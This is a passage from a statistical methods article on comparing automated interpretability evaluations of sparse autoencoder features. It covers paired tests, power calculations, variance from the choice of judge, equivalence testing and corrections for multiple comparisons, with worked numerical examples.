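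Repeated judge calls, paraphrases and draws for one feature all belong to that feature's cluster. Features can also form larger clusters, such as when an evaluation covers several layers of a model and the same concept appears in many of them. For this reason, Jedryszek and Crook resampled each concept together with all its layers. Features from a single SAE can usually be treated as independent if they are drawn at random and texts are sampled separately for each. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), a study of SAEs trained with different seeds, describes this kind of separate sampling.

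A similar mistake can make the standard error too large. The formula √(p(1 − p)/n) is only for scores of 0 or 1. Applied to the 200 feature scores, which are fractions, it gives 0.028, three times the correct value. Miller points out that the technical report on the Llama 3 models used this formula for fractional scores.

### Three tests of a paired difference

The paired t-test, the bootstrap and the sign-flip permutation test all use one difference per feature. Suppose the 200 differences have a mean of 0.02 and a variance of 0.0175, which gives a standard deviation of 0.132.

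For the t-test, the evaluator divides the mean difference by its standard error, which gives t = 0.02/0.0094 = 2.14. If the true mean difference were zero, the t distribution with 199 degrees of freedom gives a probability of about 0.03 for a t at least this far from zero. This is the p-value. The 95% interval for the true difference is 0.02 ± 1.97 × 0.0094, or 0.002 to 0.038. With separate feature sets, the same gap would have a p-value of 0.14. The t-test requires independent features and a mean difference that is roughly normal over repeated samples, but the scores don't have to be normal.

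For the bootstrap, the evaluator resamples features as before, keeping each feature's two scores together, and computes the mean difference each time. The middle 95% of these means form the interval. To get a p-value, the evaluator subtracts 0.02 from every difference so they average zero, then counts how often a resampled mean is at least 0.02 from zero. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, includes this version. The bootstrap also requires independent features, and enough of them to represent the whole SAE. With 10 features, its interval is typically almost a fifth narrower than the t-test's, but with 200 the difference is about 1%.

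The sign-flip permutation test relies on the fact that, if the two designs were interchangeable, swapping their scores on any feature would be equally likely to produce the observed data:

1. Compute the observed mean difference.
2. Flip the sign of each feature's difference with probability one half, and compute the mean again.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
4. Count the means at least as far from zero as the observed one. Add one to the count and divide by 10,001 to get the p-value.

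With few features, the evaluator can list every combination of signs. Take five differences of 0.10, 0.05, 0.05, 0.15 and −0.05, which have a mean of 0.06. Of the 32 combinations, 8 have a mean at least that far from zero, so p = 0.25. Even if all five differences were positive, p could not fall below 2/32, or about 0.06.

The sign-flip test assumes that, without a true effect, a difference of any given size is equally likely to be positive or negative. A prompt could break this assumption without changing the average score, for example by raising 90% of true scores by 0.01 and lowering the rest by 0.09. With 200 features, the test would still be approximately valid for the mean. The older sign test would tend to favor this prompt because it only counts how many features improve.

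For bounded scores such as detection accuracy, the three tests should nearly agree once there are a hundred or more features. If they don't, a few features with large differences are probably responsible, and the evaluator should look at them. Skew is more common near the top of the scale, where scores have more room to fall than to rise. With fewer than about 30 features and visible skew, the t-test's normal approximation and the sign-flip test's symmetry assumption are both doubtful, so adding features is better than choosing another test.

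Ties are common with only twenty verdicts per feature. In the running example, about 15% of the differences would be exactly zero. These ties should stay in the data, since removing them makes the average effect look larger. The median is not a good replacement for the mean, because it will often be exactly zero even when the mean is not.

McNemar's test, a common choice for right-or-wrong answers, compares how often only the first design is right with how often only the second is. It is suitable when there is one item per feature, but if applied to all 4,000 pairs of verdicts, it would ignore that they are clustered by feature.

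### Evidence from language-model benchmarks

Miller's advice is about benchmarks that test language models with questions, but a feature plays the same role as a question. Miller treats the questions as a random sample from a larger population and recommends reporting standard errors, clustering them where questions are related, analysing paired differences and planning the sample size in advance. When two models are compared, Miller also recommends reporting the correlation between their scores. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for ordinary averages.

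One of Miller's examples understates the benefit of pairing. In it, two models have scores uniformly distributed from 0 to 1, with a correlation of 0.5. Miller says pairing reduces the variance of the difference between their scores by a third, from 1/6 to 1/9. The formula for the variance of a difference gives a reduction of half, to 1/6 − 2 × 1/24 = 1/12.

Miller also advises against lowering a model's temperature just to reduce noise. Suppose the probability of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across true-or-false questions. At temperature zero, the model always gets a given question right or always gets it wrong. The variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4, and averaging repeated answers can no longer reduce the total variance.

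Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured two kinds of noise on over 100,000 pairs of models. Prediction noise is the variation between repeated answers to the same question, and data noise is the variation due to the choice of questions. On a test of code reasoning, prediction noise was larger at temperature 0.8 and data noise was larger at 0.2, but the total was similar at both temperatures. In paired comparisons, prediction noise was usually larger than data noise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a typical unpaired comparison needed a gap of 11 percentage points to reach p = 0.05. Either pairing or averaging over repeated answers reduced this to 8 points, and doing both reduced it to between 2 and 4.

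When the data points are features, data noise corresponds to the variance of the prompt's true effect across features (0.0025 in the running example), and prediction noise corresponds to the variance between repeated evaluations of one feature (0.0150 for the two designs together). Pairing therefore makes extra items per feature less wasteful. For the same number of verdicts, halving the number of features and doubling the items per feature raises the variance of one design's mean by 57%, but raises the variance of the paired difference by only 14%.

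Wang also found that the standard error of a paired difference is usually close to that of a single model's score. In the running example, both are 0.0094. However, Wang's data come only from tests with right and wrong answers, and the analysis leaves out clustering, so this finding needs checking before anyone applies it to feature scores.

A paired test also requires the score for each item or feature, which papers often don't publish. Chandrahas compared nine language models using only their published averages on a benchmark of 14,042 questions, so the test had to be unpaired. After correction for multiple comparisons, three of the eight gaps between models next to each other in the ranking were not significant. Publishing the scores for each feature would let other researchers run the stronger paired test.

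### What the tests treat as fixed

Resampling features supports a conclusion about the whole SAE they came from. An evaluator who cares only about the 200 chosen features can leave out the variation in the true effect between features, which lowers the standard error from 0.0094 to 0.0087. With 200 items per feature, the standard error is 0.0045 for the whole SAE and 0.0027 for the chosen features, which is a larger gap. If someone picked the features by hand, only a conclusion about those features is justified, whichever test produced the p-value.

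All three tests treat the judge, its instructions, the corpus sample and the trained SAE as fixed, so a p-value of 0.001 from one judge doesn't show that another judge would prefer the same design.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) estimates how much uncertainty this leaves out. In tests of safety and political-ideology ratings, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70% smaller than ones that also covered the choice of judge and prompt. On 141 safety items with three judges, overall differences between judges accounted for 44% of the variance, and their disagreements about particular items for another 17%. In a simulation of 2,000 matches between chatbots, based on scores from three language-model judges, the usual 95% intervals contained the average over all judges and prompts only 78% of the time. More matches narrowed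 the intervals but left them centred on the result for one judge and one prompt.

Most of these figures are for the average score of one system. They overstate the problem for paired comparisons, because a judge's general strictness cancels out when two designs are compared. A judge's preference for one design's style of description still affects the difference. If these preferences have a standard deviation of σ for each design, averaging over M judges leaves a variance of 2σ²/M in the difference, no matter how many features the team adds. With σ = 0.005 and one judge, the standard error in the running example rises from 0.0094 to 0.012.

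Messing found an effect of this kind on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of AI agents, where models' relative scores depended on the software that ran them. The published intervals separated four of 16 pairs of neighboring models, but intervals that included this effect separated none. When Jin and colleagues compared five SAE methods, changing the judge shifted the methods' means by amounts that varied with a standard deviation of 0.0027. Sampling 128 features would produce about that much variation by itself, so there is no clear sign that either judge favored a method. Both judges came from the same company, though, and two unrelated judges might differ more.

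Messing's intervals account for the variation that comes from using new judges and prompts. They are too wide for a claim about a fixed set of judges, where they contained the true value 99 to 100% of the time in simulations.

### SAEs whose features do not correspond

Feature 317 in one SAE has no connection to feature 317 in another, so the simplest way to compare two SAEs is to score a random sample of features from each and add the variances of the two means. Jin and colleagues scored 128 features per SAE. If the scores have a standard deviation of about 0.08, as assumed earlier, the difference between two SAEs has a standard error of 0.08 × √(2/128) = 0.01. Their method leads Batch TopK by 0.003, about a third of a standard error, and plain TopK by 0.048, almost five standard errors. Chanin applies the same rule to whole runs of 1,000 features, where a standard deviation of 0.004 per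 run gives a standard error of 0.006 for the difference between two SAEs.

The two SAEs can still share a corpus sample and a judge, which removes shifts common to both. A score copied from another paper may come from a different mixture of test texts. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* lists two random windows and ten weighted toward high activations in its SAEBench test, the reverse of the mixture described earlier for that benchmark. If all the weighted windows activate the feature, a judge that always answers "none" would score 0.14 on the paper's mixture, compared with 0.71 on the earlier one.

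Dropping rarely firing features can bias a comparison of random samples. Matching on activation frequency partly corrects this bias. The evaluator sorts features into frequency bands, compares the SAEs' scores within each band, and averages the differences using the same band weights for both SAEs. Matching also reduces noise, but only to the extent that frequency predicts the score. If frequency explains 10% of the variance in scores, the standard error falls by about 5%.

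Matching features by frequency can also hide a real difference. If a new training method produces clearer features by replacing very frequent, vague ones with rarer, specific ones, a comparison at equal frequency does not measure that improvement.

Jedryszek and Crook ran into a different problem when they compared stable and unstable features within one SAE. A feature was stable if SAEs trained with other random seeds contained a similar one. When they matched the two groups on frequency, both ended up with very frequent features, hardly any of which were interpretable, and the groups did not differ. Among 141 less frequent features, 9 of the 17 stable ones passed the judge's test, compared with 8 of the other 124. Jedryszek and Crook acknowledge that they chose this frequency range knowing where stability helped, so this result may overstate the effect. Reporting the gap in each frequency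 band would show whether differences like these are lost in an average.

Decoder similarity allows closer matching. Each SAE feature adds a fixed direction to the reconstructed activation, and two features can be compared by the cosine similarity of their directions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. An assignment algorithm can pair features one to one to maximize total similarity. Since it also pairs features that have little in common, the evaluator needs a minimum similarity, such as the 0.7 that Jedryszek and Crook required for both the decoder and the encoder. Even then, two features with similar directions may fire on somewhat different texts. The method also works only if both SAEs use activations from the same layer of the same model.

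The matched features can then go through a paired test, but they are not a random sample. In the protein model, features for single amino acids recurred across seeds 56% of the time, and those for annotated biological functions only 15%. Suppose 40% of the features in each of two SAEs have a match and score the same, while the other 60% differ by 0.05 on average. The true gap is 0.03, but the matched comparison finds none. The evaluator can recover it by scoring both kinds of feature:

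total gap = w × gap among matched features + (1 − w) × gap among unmatched features

Here w is the share of features with a match, and the evaluator estimates the unmatched gap from independent samples. If the two SAEs have different shares, each SAE's mean needs its own weights. For example, one-to-one matching between SAEs with 16,000 and 65,000 features covers at most a quarter of the larger SAE's features.

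## The smallest difference an evaluation can detect

In the running example, the paired comparison of 200 features has a standard error of 0.0094, which is used to calculate both the significance threshold and the minimum detectable difference. The significance threshold is the observed difference above which a result is statistically significant. The minimum detectable difference is the smallest true difference that the evaluation would detect with a stated probability, usually 80%. It is larger than the threshold, and it is the figure to use when choosing how many features to score.

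### From the threshold to 80% power

A normally distributed quantity is more than 1.96 standard deviations from its mean 5% of the time. A two-sided test at the 5% level therefore has a threshold of 1.96 standard errors, or 0.018 in the running example.

Suppose the new prompt's true gain is exactly 0.018. Observed gains scatter evenly around that value, so half of them fall below the threshold, and the evaluation misses the gain half the time. Its power, the probability of declaring the true difference significant, is only 50%. For 80% power, the true difference must be far enough above the threshold that only a fifth of observed differences fall short of it. A normal quantity lands more than 0.84 standard deviations below its mean 20% of the time, so

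minimum detectable difference = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.80 × standard error

The smallest detectable difference is 0.026 for the paired design, where both methods share the same features, and 0.038 for two separate sets of 200 features. If the true gain is 0.02, the chance of detecting it is 57% with shared features and 31% with separate ones. Sharing the test items as well raises the chance to 81%.

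The 80% power level is a convention. According to Kaplan, the minimum detectable difference is 1.16 times as large at 90% power and 1.29 times as large at 95%. Keeping it the same size as at 80% would take 1.34 times as many features at 90% power and 1.66 times as many at 95%.

Solving for the number of features n gives

n = 7.85 × variance of the difference per feature / (true difference)²

where 7.85 is 2.80 squared, before rounding. The table applies this to the three designs of the running example. For separate features, each design needs its own set of the size shown.

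| True difference | Separate features | Shared features | Shared features and items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 118 | 55 | 31 |
| 0.03 | 327 | 153 | 87 |
| 0.02 | 736 | 343 | 196 |
| 0.01 | 2,940 | 1,370 | 785 |
| 0.005 | 11,800 | 5,490 | 3,140 |

Miller uses the same formula for benchmark questions and calculates that detecting a gap of 3 percentage points takes 969 questions. The calculation uses the variance of 1/9 from the pairing example above; with the correct value of 1/12, the result is 727. Miller concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions. Detecting a gap of the same size between interpretability methods takes fewer features, because a feature's score averages many verdicts, so score differences vary much less across features than across single questions. In the running example, 153 shared features are enough to detect a gap of 0.03.

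The noise also depends on where scores lie on the scale. Kaplan compared language models on 30 questions, each in six wordings. The smallest detectable change was about 3 points when a model gave the desired answer about 95% of the time, but about 6.5 to 11 points for models at 85% and 63%. Feature scores with a mean of 0.92 likewise tend to vary less than scores with a mean of 0.75, so a sample size that worked for one metric or SAE may be too small for another.

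### What small evaluations get wrong

An evaluation with low power can miss real improvements, and it tends to overestimate the ones it detects. Suppose the new prompt's true gain is 0.005. With 200 shared features, the observed difference has to exceed 0.018 to be significant, which happens in about 8% of evaluations. Those significant differences have an average size of 0.022, more than four times the true gain, and about one in 13 of them has the wrong sign. Even when the true gain is 0.02, the significant differences average 0.026.

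Such errors spread through a literature if researchers mostly publish significant results. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) looked for this problem in language-processing research by comparing the gains papers claimed on eight GLUE tasks and SQuAD 2.0 with the smallest gain each test set could detect. On the three smallest test sets, the average claimed gain was below that minimum. For example, the smallest detectable gain on MRPC, which has 1,725 test items, was 1.62 percentage points, while the average claimed gain was 0.63. Most of the papers reported no significance test on the test set. Card and colleagues estimated that 46% of the comparisons had adequate power and that about 51% would have been significant.

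### Chanin's threshold for two SAEs

Chanin calculated thresholds for the common case in which a researcher scores two SAEs once each. If he knew σ, the standard deviation of a single run, the threshold would be 1.96 × √2 × σ = 2.77σ. But he has only an estimate, s, from five runs of one SAE. If s is too small, too many chance differences will exceed a threshold of 2.77s.

The t-distribution corrects for this. It describes a normal quantity divided by an estimate of its own standard deviation, so it produces extreme values more often than the normal distribution does. With five runs there are four degrees of freedom, and the cutoff for a 5% test rises from 1.96 to 2.776. This gives

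threshold = 2.776 × √2 × s = 3.93s

For the automated interpretability score on the 65k Gemma Scope SAE, s is 0.004 and the threshold is 0.016. Chanin labels this the minimum reliable difference, but it is a significance threshold. If σ really is 0.004, a true difference of 0.016 would pass the test only about 55% of the time. Reaching 80% power takes a true difference of about 5.3σ, or 0.021. (The factor is larger than 2.80 × √2 = 3.96 because s varies too, and in some samples it sets the bar very high.)

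Chanin seems too generous in considering this score reliable from a single seed for almost any plausible comparison. His trained SAE beat the one with random weights by only 0.096, and 0.021 is more than a fifth of that gap. Variants of one training method usually differ by much less.

Averaging S runs of each SAE lowers the threshold. Chanin's formula is

threshold = t × s × √(2/S)

where t has 2S − 2 degrees of freedom. He gives the results as roughly 1.6s for three seeds and 1.0s for five, but the formula yields 2.27s and 1.46s. The printed figures are what it yields without the √2. Anyone who used them would declare two equally good SAEs different about 12% of the time with three seeds and 14% with five, instead of 5%.

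| Runs per SAE | Threshold | With s = 0.004 | True difference for 80% power | With σ = 0.004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.93s | 0.016 | 5.3σ | 0.021 |
| 3 | 2.27s | 0.009 | 3.1σ | 0.012 |
| 5 | 1.46s | 0.006 | 2.0σ | 0.008 |

The last two rows assume that the evaluator estimates s from the runs being compared. If s comes from Chanin's table instead, there are only four degrees of freedom even with five runs per SAE, and the threshold is 1.76s.

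Pooling standard deviations across SAEs is a less compute-intensive way to lower the threshold for single runs. The pooled estimate from Chanin's four SAEs is 0.0035, with 16 degrees of freedom. If the four true standard deviations are equal, this gives a threshold of 0.011 and a minimum detectable difference of about 0.015. Because the standard deviations differ almost twofold on some metrics, Chanin recommends recalculating the threshold from each SAE's own standard deviation when precision matters, but five runs are too few to do this well.

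### Dividing a budget between features and items

An evaluator with a fixed budget can score many features on a few items each, or fewer features on more items. Psychologists face the same choice between participants and trials per participant. *PowerGraph* (2022) describes an online tool that shows how statistical power varies with both numbers, and notes that changing either one can give an underpowered study adequate power.

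Let a be the part of the variance of a feature's difference that extra items can't reduce, and let b/m be the part that shrinks with the number of items m. In the running example with shared features, a is 0.0025, from the prompt's varying effect. The two designs' verdicts give b = 2 × 0.15 = 0.30. If describing a feature costs as much as c judged items, each feature costs c + m per design, and a budget of B pays for B/(c + m) features. The variance of the mean difference is then

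(a + b/m) × (c + m) / B = (ac + b + am + bc/m) / B

More items raise the term am and lower the term bc/m. The sum is smallest where the two are equal, which gives

best m = √(bc/a)

With c = 5, this is √(0.30 × 5/0.0025) = 24.5, or about 25 items per feature. The table shows the smallest difference each design can detect with a budget equivalent to 5,000 items, which is what the original design of 200 features with 20 items each uses.

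| Items per feature | Features | Minimum detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 333 | 0.028 |
| 25 | 167 | 0.026 |
| 50 | 91 | 0.027 |
| 100 | 48 | 0.030 |

Any number of items per feature from 10 to 50 is nearly as good as the best choice. With 200 items per feature, as Paulo and colleagues used, the budget would cover only 24 features and the minimum detectable difference would be about 0.036.

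The ratio of the cost of a description to the cost of judging one item is uncertain, but the best number of items per feature grows only with its square root. Paulo and colleagues put the cost of describing a million features at $200, and the cost of judging 100 detection items for each of 100,000 features at $588 with the same model, which gives a ratio of 3.4. This is probably too low, because the 40 examples used to write a description alone contain 1,280 tokens, while the judge reads about 170 tokens per item. A description should therefore cost at least seven or eight times as much as an item. The best number of items would be 20 at a ratio of 3.4 and 42 at a ratio of 15.

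The best number of items falls when features differ more for other reasons. If each design draws its own examples, which adds 0.0050 to *a*, the best number drops to 14. When comparing two SAEs, about nine items are enough, because the SAEs have no features in common and the differences between features also count towards *a*. The 14 windows in *SAEBench* are therefore a sensible number for comparing SAEs, but too few for judging a single feature.

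### When one run is not enough

Some run effects favour one design, so they don't cancel even in a paired comparison. A corpus sample with a lot of source code might suit a prompt that encourages literal descriptions. If such effects add a variance of G to the difference in each run, then R runs with n new features each give

variance of the mean difference = v/(nR) + G/R

where v is the variance of the difference per feature, 0.0175 here. Suppose the run effects have a standard deviation of 0.005. A single run then can't detect differences below 0.014 with 80% power, however many features it includes.

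The standard error estimated from a single run is also too small. With 1,000 features, the usual formula gives 0.0042, but the true value is 0.0065. A test based on the smaller value would find a significant difference between two equally good prompts about 21% of the time.

Splitting the same 1,000 features over ten runs reduces the true standard error to 0.0045. A t-test on the ten run-level differences then includes the run effects automatically. With nine degrees of freedom, 80% power requires a true difference of 3.15 standard errors instead of 2.80, so the minimum detectable difference is 0.014. With five runs of 200 features it is 0.018, partly because having only four degrees of freedom raises the requirement to 3.76 standard errors. Ten small runs are better than five larger ones here, unless each run requires substantial setup, such as collecting activations from a new corpus sample.

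### Power by simulation

The formulas assume that the mean difference is roughly normal and that its variance is known. Simulation can handle skewed scores, ties, missing features and run effects. Card and colleagues recommend writing down a process that generates data like the planned evaluation's, and then applying the planned test to many simulated datasets. If a pilot study has scored both designs on the same features, the procedure is:

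1. Choose a number of features n and a true difference worth detecting, such as 0.02.
2. Shift the pilot's per-feature differences so that their mean is 0.02.
3. Draw n of the shifted differences at random with replacement, and run the planned test on them.
4. Repeat this several thousand times. The power is the share of simulated datasets in which the test finds a significant difference in the right direction.

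This predicts power only for the number of items per feature used in the pilot. To try other numbers, the evaluator has to simulate individual verdicts by drawing a true score and a prompt effect for each feature, then generating right and wrong answers with the probabilities they imply. Adding a random shift for each run takes one more line of code.

Ready-made sample-size calculators can underestimate how many features a comparison needs. The formula in Chandrahas's software library compares two proportions and treats each right-or-wrong item as independent. For a gain from 0.80 to 0.82, this kind of calculation gives about 6,000 verdicts per design, or 300 features with 20 items each. If each design is tested on a separate set of features, each set needs 736 features, because verdicts on the same feature are correlated. The library's simulation option has a correlation setting, but it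 represents items that are hard for both systems and doesn't account for the correlation among verdicts that share a description.

### The danger of a small pilot

A pilot with 20 features estimates the standard deviation of the differences too roughly for planning. Suppose the estimate equals the true value, 0.132, so that detecting a gain of 0.02 would take 343 features. The 95% interval for the standard deviation still runs from 0.76 to 1.46 times the estimate. Because the required number of features is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, its interval runs from about 200 to 730. A pilot with 100 features would narrow this to between 260 and 460.

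Five repeated runs give an even less certain estimate of σ. Chanin's interval extends from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, so the number of runs needed could be anywhere from about a third of the calculated number to eight times that number. One precaution is to plan with a standard deviation near the upper end of the interval. For the pilot with 20 features, planning with a value that has only a 20% chance of being below the true standard deviation means using about 475 features.

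The pilot's mean difference is an even less reliable guide. With 20 features, its standard error is 0.03, which is larger than the effect the team hopes to find. Suppose the true gain is 0.02 but the pilot shows 0.05. The evaluator would plan for 55 features, and the power to detect the true gain would be 20%. Such overestimates are common because teams are more likely to continue with a prompt whose pilot went well. The power calculation should instead use the smallest difference that would matter in practice.

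Earlier evaluations are often a better source for estimating the variance than a new pilot. On SQuAD 2.0, Card and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between the validation and test data, both for the differences between models and for how often two models agreed on an item. Saved per-feature scores from an earlier comparison of prompts could be used the same way, if the SAE, judge and test items are similar.

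Card and colleagues advise against calculating power from the observed difference after the experiment. This "observed power" adds no information beyond the p-value. For example, a result exactly at the significance threshold always has an observed power of 50%, whatever the sample size.

### Gaps that papers report

Paulo and colleagues compared design choices on more than 500 features and published medians and interquartile ranges, but not standard errors. In their default setup, half of the detection scores lay between 0.63 and 0.85, which suggests a standard deviation of about 0.16. With 500 shared features, the minimum detectable difference between two designs is 0.020 if their scores have a correlation of 0.5, and 0.013 if the correlation is 0.8. These values apply to means, and medians are usually somewhat noisier.

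| Change | Detection medians | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Explainer: Llama 8b to Llama 70b | 0.70 to 0.74 | 0.04 |
| Examples shown: 10 to 40 | 0.71 to 0.74 | 0.03 |
| Examples chosen: strongest to random | 0.72 to 0.74 | 0.02 |
| Activation strengths: hidden to shown | 0.73 to 0.74 | 0.01 |
| Explainer: Llama 70b to Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.74 to 0.75 | 0.01 |
| Examples shown: 40 to 60 | 0.74 to 0.73 | −0.01 |

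The first two gaps are large enough for this evaluation to detect reliably. The third is borderline on the detection score, though random examples also led by 0.03 on fuzzing. The last three are too small to detect reliably, and because the medians are rounded to two decimals, a printed gap of 0.01 could be close to zero or close to 0.02. Paulo and colleagues mostly describe these small gaps cautiously and say the benefit of more examples seems to level off. Still, a real gain of 0.01 from showing activation strengths would be easy to miss with 500 features.

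Their comparison of SAEs can't use the same features for each SAE. With 500 features per SAE, it could detect a difference as small as about 0.028. The SAE with 131,000 features scored 0.74 and the one with 16,000 scored 0.70, so that difference of 0.04 is also large enough to detect.

The standard error of 0.01 estimated earlier for the evaluation by Jin and colleagues gives a minimum detectable difference of 0.028. Of their method's four leads, only the one over plain TopK exceeds this. If the smallest lead, 0.003, were real, the evaluation would have had about a 6% chance of finding it significant, barely more than the 5% expected if there were no difference. Detecting it with 80% power would take around 10,500 features per SAE. Ghilardi and colleagues used 64 features per SAE, which would give a minimum detectable difference of 0.04 if the spread of scores were the same.

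### "Not significant" does not mean "equal"

Researchers often want to show that two designs are equally good, for example to justify a cheaper explainer. A nonsignificant difference can't show this, because a small evaluation can produce one even when the designs differ a lot. According to *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026), reading such results as "no difference" is still one of the most common errors in the scientific literature.

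An equivalence test can show that the difference between two designs is too small to matter, though no test can prove that it is exactly zero. The evaluator sets a margin, such as 0.01, and runs two one-sided tests, one to check whether the data rule out a true difference of 0.01 or more and the other to check whether they rule out −0.01 or less. If both tests reject at the 5% level, the evaluator can conclude that the designs are equivalent within the margin. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −0.01 and 0.01. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each side has its own 5% test.

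Suppose the running example's two prompts differ by an observed 0.004. The conclusion depends on how many features the team scored:

| Shared features | 90% interval | Significant difference? | Equivalent within 0.01? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | −0.011 to 0.019 | No | No |
| 2,000 | −0.001 to 0.009 | No | Yes |
| 10,000 | 0.002 to 0.006 | Yes | Yes |

The result is inconclusive with 200 features, but with 10,000 the team could conclude that one prompt is better and that the improvement is negligible.

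Showing equivalence takes at least as much data as finding a difference of the same size. If the true difference is zero, an 80% chance of passing both one-sided tests requires a margin of 2.93 standard errors. A margin of 0.01 then takes about 1,500 shared features. If the true difference is 0.004, it takes about 3,000, because the true difference is only 0.006 from one limit of the margin. A team that only needs to know that a cheaper explainer is not worse by more than 0.01 can run one of the two tests, which takes about 1,080 features if the explainers are equally good.

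Paulo and colleagues say the model-written descriptions are similar to human ones, and the median detection score was 0.74 for both Llama 70b and the human. But they had human descriptions for only 100 features. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.16 and the two sets have a correlation of 0.5, the 90% interval for the difference would extend about 0.026 in each direction. The data therefore can't rule out a gap almost as large as the one between showing the explainer 10 examples and showing it 40.

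### Setting the margin

*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) recommends setting the margin in advance, based on the smallest effect of interest. Otherwise an evaluator can look at the confidence interval and choose a margin just wide enough to contain it. Tomek and colleagues suggest asking what difference would change a decision, or whether the field already has a standard. Drug regulators, for instance, consider two versions of a drug equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of their measured levels lies between 0.80 and 1.25.

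Automated interpretability has no such standard, so evaluators have to justify a margin using known differences. Switching from Llama 70b to Llama 8b lowered the median detection score by 0.04. Someone who would reject that loss but accept a quarter of it would choose a margin of 0.01. On the *SAEBench* score, the same margin is about a tenth of the gap between Chanin's trained and random SAEs. The two scales differ, so one margin won't suit every metric.

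Kaplan instead reports the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% interval, so that readers can apply their own margin. For the 200 features in the table above, this range is ±0.019. Kaplan also compares the results with reference margins, but acknowledges not having fixed them before the measurements.

Two designs can also pass an equivalence test because the evaluation is insensitive. If a judge guesses on nearly every item, all designs score about 0.50, and with enough features any two will pass. Kaplan guarded against this by fine-tuning models on known amounts of harmful data and checking that the measurement detected the change. An evaluator of explanations could include a design known to be worse, such as an explainer that sees only a few examples. If the evaluation can't tell that design from the others, a finding of equivalence is very little evidence that the designs are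 equally good.

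## Choosing among several designs and across retrained models

The calculations so far compare two designs that the team chose before seeing any scores. But a team may try ten prompts and report the best one. That prompt's high score is partly due to luck, as are the scores of the highest-scoring features of an SAE.

### The lead that chance produces

Suppose ten prompts are equally good, and the mean score of each has an independent standard error of 0.01. The highest of ten values from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning prompt is expected to score 0.015 above the true mean that all ten share. This expected excess is 0.006 with two prompts, 0.012 with five and 0.019 with 20.

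Chance can also keep the best prompt from ranking first. If one of the ten is truly better than the other nine by 0.01, it ranks first only about a third of the time.

Scoring all the prompts on the same features helps, because noise they share doesn't affect their order. In the running example, a paired difference has a standard error of 0.0094, which corresponds to an independent error of 0.0066 for each prompt. The best of ten equally good prompts would then score about 0.010 above their average by chance.

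The same reasoning applies to Jin and colleagues' comparison of five SAE methods, where the top method led the next by 0.003. Plain TopK was clearly worse than the other four. If those four were equally good and each score had a standard error of 0.007, the gap between first and second place would average 0.005, which is larger than the reported lead.

### Fewer comparisons, or stricter ones

Ten designs form 45 pairs. If the designs are equally good and a team runs an ordinary 5% test on every pair, it finds at least one significant difference in about 63% of evaluations. If it only compares nine new designs with a baseline, the figure falls to 27%, and with one planned comparison it is 5%. The easiest remedy is to decide in advance which comparisons matter.

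When several comparisons do matter, Holm's correction keeps the chance of even one false positive at or below 5%:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. With five comparisons, check the smallest against 0.05/5, the next against 0.05/4, and so on up to 0.05/1.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its limit. Only the ones before it are significant.

Benjamini and Hochberg's method of false-discovery control is less strict. It limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results to 5%. The i-th smallest of m p-values has a limit of 0.05 × i/m. The largest p-value within its limit is significant, and so are all smaller ones. The table shows the results of both methods for five new prompts that a team compared with a baseline.

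| Prompt | p-value | Holm limit | Significant? | False-discovery limit | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.004 | 0.0100 | Yes | 0.01 | Yes |
| B | 0.012 | 0.0125 | Yes | 0.02 | Yes |
| C | 0.020 | 0.0167 | No | 0.03 | Yes |
| D | 0.030 | 0.0250 | No | 0.04 | Yes |
| E | 0.210 | 0.0500 | No | 0.05 | No |

False-discovery control suits a team that wants a shortlist for further testing, where one wrong entry does little harm. Holm's correction is better for a published claim that a particular prompt beats the baseline. It is valid no matter how the comparisons are correlated, while the Benjamini–Hochberg method for false-discovery control assumes they are independent or positively related.

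Software often reports adjusted p-values instead of limits. For Holm's method, it multiplies the p-values, sorted from smallest to largest, by 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, then raises any result lower than the previous one to match it. Prompts C and D both have an adjusted p-value of 0.060.

The same kind of tie appears in Chandrahas's comparison of nine language models. Three gaps between neighboring models have an adjusted p-value of 0.065. A rough calculation puts their uncorrected values at about 0.02 to 0.03, so all three would have counted as significant without the correction. The correction covers all 36 pairs of models, not just the eight neighboring pairs. The other five gaps share an adjusted value of 0.0036, the lowest that 10,000 permutations can produce with 36 comparisons. With 10,000 permutations, no result could pass Holm's correction in a set of more than 500 comparisons, so sets that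 large need more permutations.

### Confirming the winner on new features

Correcting for multiple comparisons limits false positives, but it leaves the winner's estimated lead too large. A team can solve both problems by picking the best prompt on one set of features, then scoring it and the baseline on new features with new texts. This second step is a single planned comparison, so it needs no correction, and its estimate of the gain has no selection bias.

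Scoring ten prompts on 200 features, with 20 items per feature, takes 40,000 verdicts. By the earlier power calculation, confirming a gain of 0.02 between two prompts takes 343 features scored under both, or about 14,000 more verdicts.

The final estimate should come from the new features alone, because averaging in the first-round score would bring back part of the bias. If the winner fails and the team then tests the runner-up, the correction has to include that second comparison.

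### Choices that readers don't see

Readers can only account for comparisons they know about. A team that can choose among four metrics, three judge prompts and two rules for excluding rare features has 24 possible ways to analyze one pair of designs. If the designs were equally good and the analyses independent, there would be a 71% chance that at least one analysis showed a significant difference at the 5% level. Real analyses overlap, so the true chance is lower, but still well above 5%.

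This problem can arise even if the team runs only one of the 24. If it excludes rare features after seeing that their scores are noisy, it might have kept them had the scores been different, so the p-value understates how easily chance could have led to a significant result. Disclosing such a choice, as Jedryszek and Crook did with their frequency range, lets readers discount the result.

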